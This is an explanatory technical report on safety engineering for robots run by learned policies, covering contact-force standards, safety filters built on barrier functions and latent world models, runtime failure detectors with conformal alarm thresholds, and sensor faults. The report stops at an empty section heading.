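The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision incorporated the requirements for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. But ISO (2025) still describes that document as a companion to the standard.

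IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that the second part of the standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part, such as a hand against a table, from transient contact, in which it pushes a body part that can move away. These correspond roughly to the steady force and the impact calculated above. The standard limits both force, which usually matters for broad contact with the robot's arm, and pressure, which matters for sharp edges on tools and workpieces.

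ISO's specification *Robotics* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) covers how to measure these forces and pressures, including the instruments and their calibration. An assessor should take the limit values from the standard itself, which ISO sells, and measure contact at the highest speed the controller allows, because the policy's usual speed can change with further training. Practice made the plug-inserting policy about three times faster in the hardest phase of its task. If the arm's speed at contact had also tripled, the impact force would have tripled as well.

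ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, covers industrial robot applications and doesn't apply to medical uses or healthcare. A robot that helps a patient out of bed could therefore need very similar contact limits and still fall outside the standard.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An arm on a fixed base usually has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off. This stops the arm, although it may leave a person's hand trapped. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if they lose power. Locking its joints doesn't solve the problem, because a rigid robot still topples if it was mid-step.

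A fall that lowers a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, compared with 0.5 joules for the 274-newton impact in the arm example. An energy tank that cuts the torques to zero would cause this kind of fall. Zanella and colleagues note that walking needs a continuous supply of energy, so it would also drain a tank that never refills.

A safer stop keeps the balance controller running while the robot puts down its load and kneels or sits, then cuts the power. This takes time and depends on the controller, sensors and battery still working, so engineers have to treat them as safety equipment. It also does not settle what the robot should do if the balance controller itself has failed. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, was still being drafted in 2025.

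### Harm at low force

A robot can tip a beaker of acid over someone's arm, or hand them a knife blade-first, with a few newtons and very little energy. Ten newtons is a light press through a fingertip with a contact area of one square centimetre, but the pressure is a hundred times higher through one square millimetre of blade. The pressure limits in the standard address sharp edges, but a controller that limits only force has no information about what the gripper is holding.

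In 144 simulated trials, Cao and colleagues gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object. The robot never completed the task, but every trial counted as safe because force, torque and passivity stayed within their limits. Such a mistake only wastes time when the object is a connector, but it could be dangerous if the objects were two bottles of medicine.

Besides misread goals like this one, Kim and colleagues describe failures of procedural safety, in which a robot does steps in the wrong order or ignores their preconditions, such as pouring before checking that there is a cup underneath. Engineers can write rules against many low-force harms, for example by requiring the robot to keep open containers upright or turn blades away from people. But the robot has to recognise the container or blade before it can follow the rule, so this protection depends on perception, unlike a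 cap on stiffness.

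## Safety filters that replace dangerous actions

Caps on force and energy apply to every movement, whatever the gripper is holding. A safety filter instead checks each action a policy proposes. It predicts whether the robot could still avoid a forbidden state after taking the action, then passes the action on or replaces it. Gao and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and an intervention mechanism, which supplies a different one. The filter doesn't change the policy, so engineers can keep the same filter when they retrain the policy.

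### Braking in front of an obstacle

Suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a glass and can slow down by at most 2 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, so it can avoid the glass only if

v²/4 ≤ 0.05, which gives v ≤ √0.2 ≈ 0.45 metres per second.

A gripper moving at 0.6 metres per second needs 9 cm to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 5 cm from a glass, no action can prevent a collision. The filter therefore has to keep the robot out of states where a collision is unavoidable. For each proposed action, it predicts the gripper's next speed and distance from the glass. If the gripper could no longer stop in time, the filter replaces the action with braking.

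Delays lower the speed limit. If the filter checks 15 times a second, the gripper may travel for another fifteenth of a second before it starts to brake. The condition becomes v/15 + v²/4 ≤ 0.05, and the limit falls to 0.33 metres per second. Gao and colleagues also point out that a filter needs recent estimates of the robot's state, a workable alternative action, and rules for handing control back without constant switching.

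### Barrier functions and reachability analysis

A control barrier function, b(x), turns the state x into a number that is zero or positive when the robot is safe. For the gripper it could be b = distance − v²/4, the gap that would remain after the hardest possible braking. The filter then chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −α × b(x),

where db/dt is how fast b changes under that action and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The smaller b gets, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops below zero.

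At 5 cm and 0.3 m/s, b is 2.75 cm. The filter then lets the policy accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s² if α is 20 per second, but makes it brake at 1.1 m/s² or more if α is 5 per second. A smaller α therefore leads to earlier and gentler corrections. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers applications such as car safety systems and a robot walking across stepping stones.

Someone still has to find a suitable b, which is hard for a complicated robot. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes one from a description of failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give its central equation, the safety Bellman equation, as

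V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

- s is the current state, here the gripper's distance and speed.
- a is an action, and the maximum runs over every action the robot could take.
- f(s, a) is the state that follows.
- ℓ(s) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the glass, and is negative once the robot has failed.
- V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from now on if it always takes the safest action.

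V is negative exactly when failure has become unavoidable. For the gripper, V equals the b defined above, so at 5 cm and 0.6 metres per second it is 5 − 9 = −4 cm. The minimum captures the worst moment of a trial, which an average can hide. Solving the equation also gives the fallback, which is the safest action because it achieves the maximum. The simplest filter lets the policy act while V is positive and switches to the fallback when it isn't.

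The guarantee depends on f describing the robot correctly, the filter having the true state, and any disturbance staying within a known bound. Engineers can allow for a bounded disturbance by planning for the worst case. For example, if worn brakes might provide only 1.5 m/s² of deceleration, the speed limit in the first example drops to 0.39 m/s.

### Why contact violates the assumptions

Reachability methods commonly assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that after one step, two states are at most L times as far apart as before, for some fixed number L. Contact can violate this assumption. If two plugs start 0.1 mm apart, and one slides into the slot while the other stops on the rim, they might be 5 mm apart a step later, so L must be at least 50. Even smaller initial differences can produce the same two outcomes, so in an idealised model of the rim no finite L is large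 enough. Even L = 50 would allow a position error of 0.1 mm to grow to 5 mm after one step and 25 cm after two, which makes the prediction too loose to be useful.

The state is also harder to estimate during contact. A position error of one millimetre barely changes the braking limit, but against the hard socket described earlier it changes the force by 50 newtons. *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025) notes that vision often misses subtle deformations at the point of contact. According to Zhang and colleagues, position-based safety methods are simpler to reason about but do not measure contact force directly.

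Friction complicates the third assumption. Engineers could choose a bound wide enough to cover both a dry socket and a greasy one, but the filter might then reject every insertion, because each one would jam in the worst case. Inserting a plug, unlike the glass example, also requires touching the obstacle, so the filter has to forbid something like excessive force, which is harder to predict than distance.

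### A filter that learns from camera images

It is close to impossible to write equations for sweets sliding around in a soft bag. The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues developed learns a substitute for them in four steps:

1. A world model trains on recordings of the robot. Its encoder compresses each observation into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state after an action.
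2. People label the images in which a failure is visible. A classifier learns to give these a negative margin, ℓ(z).
3. Reinforcement learning estimates V(z) and trains a safety policy in trials that take place entirely inside the world model, so the robot doesn't need to spill anything more.
4. During use, the world model predicts the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the safety policy's action.

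The third step uses a slightly modified equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where E averages over the world model's possible predictions and γ, a number just below 1, gives the equation a single solution that training can approach.

In simulation, the researchers had an arm lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't register the problem until step 28, when they had already fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. A filter trained on an expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, reduced it to 28%. A stricter version reached 22% but left 70% of trials unfinished.

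The main physical test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model trained on 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 of deliberate spills. To produce a policy that needed correcting, the researchers trained it on demonstrations of lifting a sealed bag by its closed end. On an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 26.4%, or four runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. Without the filter, it often lost about 85%. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

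The filter fairly clearly helped, but there were too few runs to be sure by how much. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one of them, it began to intervene before the sweets fell out but couldn't prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bag as similar, but the transition model had never learned how it moves.

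They acknowledge that even a perfectly solved filter would avoid only the failures its world model can predict, and that the version they built has no formal assurance. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) examines whether a filter needs the world model, since V can also be trained directly on recorded steps. The filter still needs one if the latent state has to summarise earlier observations, because the world model updates that summary.

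### When the world model predicts the wrong outcome

A world model can predict a harmless result for a dangerous action that its recordings never covered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that it never entered in training. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive on.

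Their system, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. UNISafe turns the disagreement into a number u, after subtracting the part that comes from ordinary randomness, and replaces the safety margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) },

where ε is now the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling constant. Too much disagreement therefore counts as a failure, and because it enters the Bellman equation, the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

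A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. It uses recordings that the networks didn't train on to find a level of disagreement that familiar situations seldom exceed. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for a strange one, but not how many real dangers it misses.

In a simulated task with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. Its success rate rose from 58% without a filter to 68% with the plain filter and 72% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and left 8% of trials unfinished. In a replay of 50 recorded movements that had knocked over a real Jenga tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the plain filter.

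Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, where the networks may all make the same mistake. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures prediction errors while the robot is running by comparing the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It uses these errors to calculate a range of latent states that the robot might be in, then acts on the lowest V in that range.

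### Changing the forbidden state at runtime

A standard latent filter needs a new value function for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image instead. For example, a user who doesn't want objects swept into one corner of a table shows the system an image of objects there.

AnySafe passes this image and the current one through the encoder and a second network called a projector, then measures how similar the outputs are. The projector trains on labelled examples so that similarity reflects what matters for the constraint, such as the position of the objects. Similarity above a threshold counts as failure. During training, the system treats randomly chosen images from its recordings as forbidden, so a single value function learns to handle many constraints.

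In simulated driving, AnySafe kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting positions that allowed a safe escape, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle (90.8%). Without the projector, the figure was 83.6%. When the researchers calibrated the threshold to keep the car 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres away, its closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, including a small safety margin. On a real Franka arm sweeping objects across a table, AnySafe did better than a set of three fixed filters, because users could forbid areas that none of the three covered.

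Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe only with the kinds of constraint images that were in the world model's training data. Because users specify constraints with images, the method suits visible harm. A user could perhaps give it an image of a bent prong, but an image would not show the excessive force that bends the prong.

### Safe and unsafe states that look identical

All of these filters base their decision on the latent state z. If the encoder gives a lightly resting plug and a hard-pressed one the same z, any filter that uses only z and the proposed action must make the same decision for both. It can allow the action in both cases and sometimes bend a prong, or replace it in both cases and sometimes stop a harmless insertion. A better value function doesn't help, because the encoder has already discarded the difference.

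Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose world model makes no prediction errors and whose latent signals always indicate safety, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. They prove that no monitor placed after the encoder can detect this failure, not even one that checks for prediction errors.

Whether the filter can guarantee safety depends on how the discarded quantity changes over time. Suppose the encoder keeps a robot's position but discards its motor's temperature, which doesn't affect the movement. If the excess heat grows by 10% a step, it is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps, even though every prediction of position has been correct. If it shrinks by 10% a step, less than 1% remains. Mootz and colleagues prove that when the discarded part shrinks like this, the filter can still certify safety if it keeps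 one margin for the world model's errors and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder can't distinguish.

With this second margin, a filter enforcing a force limit of 20 newtons could stop at an estimated 15 newtons if states with the same z differ by at most 5 newtons. If they differ by 30 newtons, no threshold keeps the force within the limit, and the filter would have to forbid all contact.

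If the camera never recorded the missing information, the robot needs another sensor. If the image contains the information but the encoder discarded it, a different encoder could recover it.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a safety filter when the camera misses important information. A Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

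The camera-only filter intervened, often too early, but its safety policy usually left the pan where it was because the filter's world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Leaving the pan in place was dangerous, although staying still is a sensible fallback for many robots.

Simple accuracy understates how poorly the ordinary camera shows whether the wax is too hot. A linear probe judged this with 87% accuracy from the camera's images and 97% from infrared, but most images showed safe wax. With safe and unsafe cases weighted equally, the camera's accuracy was only 63%. The researchers prefer to measure mutual information, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about safety. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and infrared 0.80.

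They also trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. The timing was still erratic, because the ordinary images contained no more information about temperature than before. The extra training seems to have taught the system what lifting does to the pan, which was enough to make the fallback work.

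In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect rice on the plate, but not rice still inside the bottle. A GelSight touch sensor on the robot's finger can detect a difference in how full and empty bottles press on it. The filter here predicted the outcome of the next 16 steps without a learned value function, and switched to a prepared fallback if the predicted risk of a spill was too high.

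Before calibration, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch did this only once in 50 trials. The researchers then calibrated each filter to let through about 12% of spills. With either filter, the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials when the bottle was full. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed the movement in 18% of trials, and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

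### Measuring over-caution

Calibration turned the missing information into unnecessary refusals. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to estimate this cost from recorded trials:

1. Group recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions into cells.
2. Label each step as safe or hazardous by what happened next.
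3. Count the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

They call this share the overlap. If a cell holds 40 safe steps and one hazardous step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 41 to block the hazard. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe steps that such a filter can refuse while blocking every recorded hazard. Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is better for comparing encoders than for predicting an exact refusal rate.

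Their test used a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They compared three filters. The first used the planner's own latent state, the second used a world model that was also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
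|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

The block was visible in every image, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way every time, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. The table's fourth column, which matters most for safety, shows that the planner's filter missed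 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, even though it met its 2% target overall. This was possible because the target is an average over all hazards, and most of the others were easier to detect.

Keeping information about the block may not explain the whole gain. A similar classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, so that encoder probably also arranged the information in a more usable form. The experiment doesn't involve touch and covers only one simulated maze, with a ball that can always brake. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% target doesn't strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

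### What touch and force could add

A wrist force sensor would help a filter on a plug-inserting robot distinguish the two states that look the same to a camera. Its readings could also be used to label the training data. In the wax experiment, a program marked a recording as a failure whenever the infrared image was too bright, and a similar program could mark insertions above 20 newtons as failures. Robots without a force sensor might still benefit if their world model learned to predict force during training, as the wax model did with infrared. The encoder has to retain the force signal, though, which a team can check with a probe or the overlap before relying on the filter.

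A filter can't use touch to predict the first impact, so the robot still needs a speed cap for that moment. Touch is more useful once contact has begun, when the filter has time to react to a slipping grip or a slow rise in pressure. In the rice experiment, contact had already begun because the robot was holding the bottle.

That experiment shows that touch can make a filter less cautious without letting more failures through. However, its forbidden state was spilled rice, which the camera could see once it happened. None of the filter experiments described here treated excessive contact force as the forbidden state. The closest evidence is about policies rather than filters. Zhang and colleagues call force and torque sensing the primary safety interface for many contact-rich tasks, and Kim, Park and colleagues find that contact becomes safer when a policy uses force feedback to change its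 movement before an error grows. A filter might also benefit from force feedback, but it has to judge a movement before it happens, so it would also need a world model that can predict force.

A fairly simple experiment could directly measure how much a wrist force sensor improves a safety filter. Researchers could record plug insertions with the sensor, train one filter on images alone and another on images and force, and calibrate both to miss the same share of insertions above 20 newtons. They could then compare how many gentle insertions each filter blocks.

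## Detecting failure while a learned policy is running

A safety filter can only prevent states that have been defined for it, and many failed trials never reach one of those states. For example, the gripper may close beside the plug, or the arm may keep repeating a failed grasp. A failure detector monitors the running policy and raises an alarm when a trial shows signs of going wrong. Unlike a filter, it doesn't choose a replacement action, so a person or another program has to decide what to do next.

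### What a detector can use

A failure detector needs the least extra computation when its input is the policy's activations, because the policy computes them anyway. Engineers record the activations in successful and failed trials and train a small network to turn them into a failure score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network using only whether each trial succeeded or failed. The training pushes the highest score in a failed trial above the highest score in a successful one, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. On a physical xArm 6 arm, the detector's balanced accuracy was between 91% and 97%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector caught and the share of successes it did not flag.

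A failure detector can also use disagreement among actions. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so a program can draw several for the same observation and measure how much they vary. Comparing each new plan with the previous one where the two overlap in time takes less computation. But a policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp. A detector trained only on how inconsistent or large π0's actions were gave failing moments lower failure scores than normal ones about two-thirds of the time.

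A detector can also look for observations unlike those in successful trials, although unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) tested one such method on recorded grasps. It rated a failed grasp as more unusual than a successful one in 87.5% of pairs of cup grasps, but in only 32.6% of pairs of box grasps, which is worse than guessing. Their own detector instead predicts the consequences of a planned movement. Force and touch data are another possible input.

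### One detector from camera image to alarm

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine unfamiliar observations with disagreement among actions. Their detector, FIPER, needs no recorded failures. Each time the policy plans its next movements, the program takes four steps:

1. The policy's encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings, and two small networks process the result. One has random parameters that never change. The other has learned to copy its output on successful trials. The copy gets worse as observations become less familiar, so the distance between the two outputs measures unfamiliarity.
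2. The policy generates a batch of possible movements. The program sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each bin.
3. The program adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.
4. It raises an alarm if both totals are above their thresholds.

Entropy works better here than variance, which measures how far apart the samples are. If half the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large, but their entropy is only log 2 ≈ 0.7 because they fill just two bins. Movements spread evenly over 16 bins have an entropy of log 16 ≈ 2.8, which suggests the policy has no clear plan.

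The period over which scores are combined also matters. When Römer and colleagues scored single steps, brief anomalies caused false alarms in most successful trials. When they added up scores over the whole trial, the total grew with time, so the detector mostly recognised failed trials by their length.

### Setting the threshold from 50 successful runs

Conformal prediction, which also set a threshold for one of the safety filters, turns a tolerated false-alarm rate into an alarm threshold. Suppose engineers record 50 successful runs and note the highest score in each. They use the highest because a single crossing at any moment counts as a false alarm. For n runs and a tolerated rate α, the threshold is the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

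(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 successful runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

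That figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineers might have recorded, and any one set could easily produce a rate of 5% or 15%. Small sets also rule out strict limits. With ten runs, a 10% limit uses the highest of the ten scores, and a 9% limit would need an eleventh score. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%. They had 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for each physical one, so most of those limits were too strict for the physical tasks.

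As with the safety filter's threshold, the bound doesn't cover missed failures. A detector with random scores would also satisfy it but catch only about 10% of failures.

FIPER can replace the single threshold with a band that follows the score's usual course through a trial, and the same bound applies. The table shows averages over five tasks, three in simulation and two on physical robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Alarm times are fractions of the maximum trial length.

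| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores above the band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores above a threshold set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score above the band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The second rule gave the best combination of accuracy and speed, but the bound doesn't cover it, because many separate 10% risks add up over a trial. Even the first rule flagged more successes than the tolerated 1% to 10%, probably because the tests included successes in deliberately altered scenes that weren't in the calibration runs, such as ones with blocks of a different size.

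### Calibration under changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate a detector under conditions closer to those of use. They reran the policy with added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, then used these trials to train and calibrate the detector, which reads activations. The tests on a physical Franka arm involved larger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

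F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. With π0, the new detector had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for SAFE, an earlier detector without the altered trials. But more than half of the test trials failed, so raising an alarm every time would have scored 0.73. The results were better with π0-FAST, a variant of the same policy, where the new detector scored 0.81, SAFE scored 0.75 and a constant alarm would have scored 0.77. The detectors' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen setting might do better. F1 doesn't measure how early an alarm came.

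The altered trials are useful only if the alterations resemble the changes the robot later encounters. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that these trials don't restore the formal bound.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm 30% of the way through a trial could come before or after the robot makes its mistake. To find out which, Ma and colleagues went through simulated trials frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly stopped making progress. They collected 500 trials for each of three policies. Their detector takes activations as input. They trained it first on rough labels derived from the actions, then on hand-labelled trials that had been hardest for it to classify.

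At the detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but individual alarms may still have been late. With a policy called OpenVLA, the main version of the detector was no better than guessing at separating failed from successful trials on new tasks. The detector was not tested on a physical robot in these experiments.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measures warning time more exactly. One part of its detector scores the current camera images. The other uses the policy's proposed movements to predict a compressed description of the images that would follow, then scores that description. Either part can raise the alarm.

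In simulation, the alarm came before the start of failure by an average of 8.1% of the trial length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. A failed trial lasted 535 steps, so the warning was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π0, or 2.2 and 1.2 seconds if the robot took 20 steps a second. These averages leave out missed failures, about 14 of 75 with OpenVLA and 13 of 60 with π0. A vision-language model marked when each failure began, so the times are approximate.

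Much of the warning seems to come from recognising situations that tend to end badly. With OpenVLA, the model predicts only one step ahead, far less than the 43 steps of warning, and with π0, predicting 30 steps instead of one made almost no difference. But the proposed movements also matter. Balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67% when the researchers replaced them with movements from another trial of the same task.

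When either part of the detector can raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate can nearly double, because each part has its own allowed rate of false alarms. In one OpenVLA test that allowed each part a 15% rate, the combined detector flagged 21 of 75 successful trials (28%). With π0, it flagged 3 of 90 (about 3%).

Liu and colleagues also ran the detector on a physical two-armed robot, with 40 test trials per task. Balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. They recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so these trials don't show whether a warning would have prevented any failures.

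In the same study's simulated tests, FIPER's average alarm came after failure began, by 49% of the trial length with OpenVLA and 18% with π0. The OpenVLA comparison is somewhat unfair to FIPER because OpenVLA normally proposes a single action and the researchers had to generate artificial alternatives.

### Warning time and stopping time

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to stop. A gripper moving at 0.6 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², as in the earlier example with the glass, takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If the robot carries out 0.4 seconds of planned movement before its next observation, as in the plug experiments, new information may take that long to reach the detector. ReAP's prediction takes another 0.08 seconds, including the time the policy needs to propose its movements. The total is about 0.8 seconds, which is shorter than the average warning in simulation but may be longer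 than many individual warnings.

A slow detector can use up all the time available to intervene. Park and colleagues found that a vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per judgement when monitoring video, while their own detector took a thousandth of a second. A gripper moving at 0.6 metres per second would travel about 1.4 metres before the vision-language model produced a result.

ContactGuard checks for likely failure while the robot can still stop. It searches the policy's planned movements for a command to close the gripper. Shortly before that command is due, a world model uses the camera images and planned movements to predict the latent state just after the gripper closes. A simple classifier estimates the chance of failure from this prediction, and the robot aborts if the chance is too high. Liu and colleagues cite a calculation time of 19 milliseconds for the whole check, on different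 hardware from their own.

Zheng and colleagues tested the check on a physical robot, with 50 live trials for each of four kinds of grasp. It caught 88% of failed cup grasps, 86% of failed pencil grasps and 76% of failed towel grasps. It caught every failed box grasp, but also rejected a quarter of the good ones. Because the check starts only when the policy plans to close the gripper, it gives no warning that the robot's elbow is about to hit a shelf.

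### What force and touch could detect

Despite its name, ContactGuard uses no touch or force readings, and neither do the other detectors described here. This is a large gap for contact-rich tasks. Touch sensors can't predict the first impact, but they could detect a problem that develops more slowly.

Suppose a plug jams while an impedance controller with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m keeps moving its target into the socket at 2 centimetres per second. The force rises by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 newtons per second, so an alarm at 12 newtons leaves 0.4 seconds before the force reaches 20 newtons. A monitor that reads the force 250 times a second has plenty of time to stop the rise by holding the target still. At 5,000 N/m, the alarm leaves only 0.08 seconds, and a detector that runs once per plan would probably be too late.

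Engineers could set the alarm level with the same conformal method, using the peak force in each of 50 successful insertions. The alarm would then detect forces that are unusual for the task, but forces below the alarm level could still be unsafe, because some of those 50 insertions may have strained the socket.

### When the sensors themselves fail

A drifting touch sensor adds a false offset to every reading. If it reads 2 newtons too low, an alarm set at 20 newtons sounds when the true force reaches 22. The robot can check for drift whenever its gripper is open and touching nothing, since the reading should then be zero. A worn pad may instead register only part of the load. If it registers 70%, a 20-newton alarm sounds at about 29 newtons. The pad still reads zero when nothing touches it, so to find this fault the robot has to press on something with a known response, such as a calibrated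 spring.

Wear of this kind can go unnoticed because it makes false alarms rarer. A team that monitored only the false-alarm rate would think the detector was healthy while it missed more and more failures. Other faults are easier to recognise. For example, a perfectly constant reading suggests a broken connection or frozen software, because working sensors nearly always show a little noise.

Redundancy means measuring the same quantity in more than one way. When a gripper lifts a half-kilogram object, the load at the wrist should rise by 4.9 newtons, and the drag on the fingertip pads should add up to the same amount. If the pads measure 3.4 newtons, one of the two measurements is wrong, and a third estimate from the joint torques can help decide which. The comparison has to use the drag, not the squeeze, because the fingers squeeze in opposite directions and those forces cancel at the wrist.

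Comparing sensors can miss small faults because their readings normally differ. If the wrist reading is accurate to 1 newton and the joint estimate to 3, a disagreement of less than 4 newtons could be normal error, so the force limit needs a margin for it. Sensors can also fail together if they share a power supply or heat up at the same time. Camera-based checks have a similar weakness. FIPER uses the policy's own image encoder, so both of its scores might stay low if the image froze on a normal scene.

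An attacker can make false sensor readings look plausible. Readings that are too low could lead the robot to press harder, and ones that are too high could stop it repeatedly. Checks for missing noise or impossible values may not catch this, and redundant sensors won't reveal it if they all send their data over one connection that the attacker controls. Sensors that work on different physical principles and use separate wiring are harder to falsify together, and authenticated messages make data harder to alter in transit. The cap on stiffness and target distance doesn't use the force reading, so it still limits steady force when that reading is false, provided the joint position readings are correct.

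### What the robot should do after an alarm

Before contact, the robot can usually stop and look again. If it is already pressing on something, stopping the arm in place keeps the force on, because the controller acts like a spring stretched between the gripper and its target position. It is better to move the target back to the gripper's actual position, which releases most of the force, and then retreat slowly along the path the gripper came by. For a half-inserted plug, this means pulling straight out, because moving sideways could bend the prongs.

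Neither response is always safe. A robot holding a pan over a hotplate has to move the pan, and a humanoid has to keep its balance. Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each stage of the task and test it as carefully as they test the task itself. The ContactGuard trials measured whether the decision to abort was correct but not how well the robot recovered afterwards.

False alarms also affect the choice. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day and 5% of them fail. At the rates in the second row of the FIPER table, the detector would raise about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones, so 12% of its alarms would be real. The more conservative first row would give 36 correct alarms and 152 false ones. An operator answering all of them would soon stop taking them seriously. The robot could instead respond to a first alarm by slowing down and looking again, and call for help only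 if the score stays high or a second attempt fails. When the possible harm is serious, such as a trapped hand, one alarm should be enough for it to call for help.

A person may take minutes to answer, so the robot should first move to a position it can hold safely, setting down any load if possible. It should send the operator the recent video, the force trace and the score that set off the alarm. It should then wait for permission to continue, even if the score falls back below the threshold, because stopping alone may have lowered the score.

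## What physical trials can establish about failure rates

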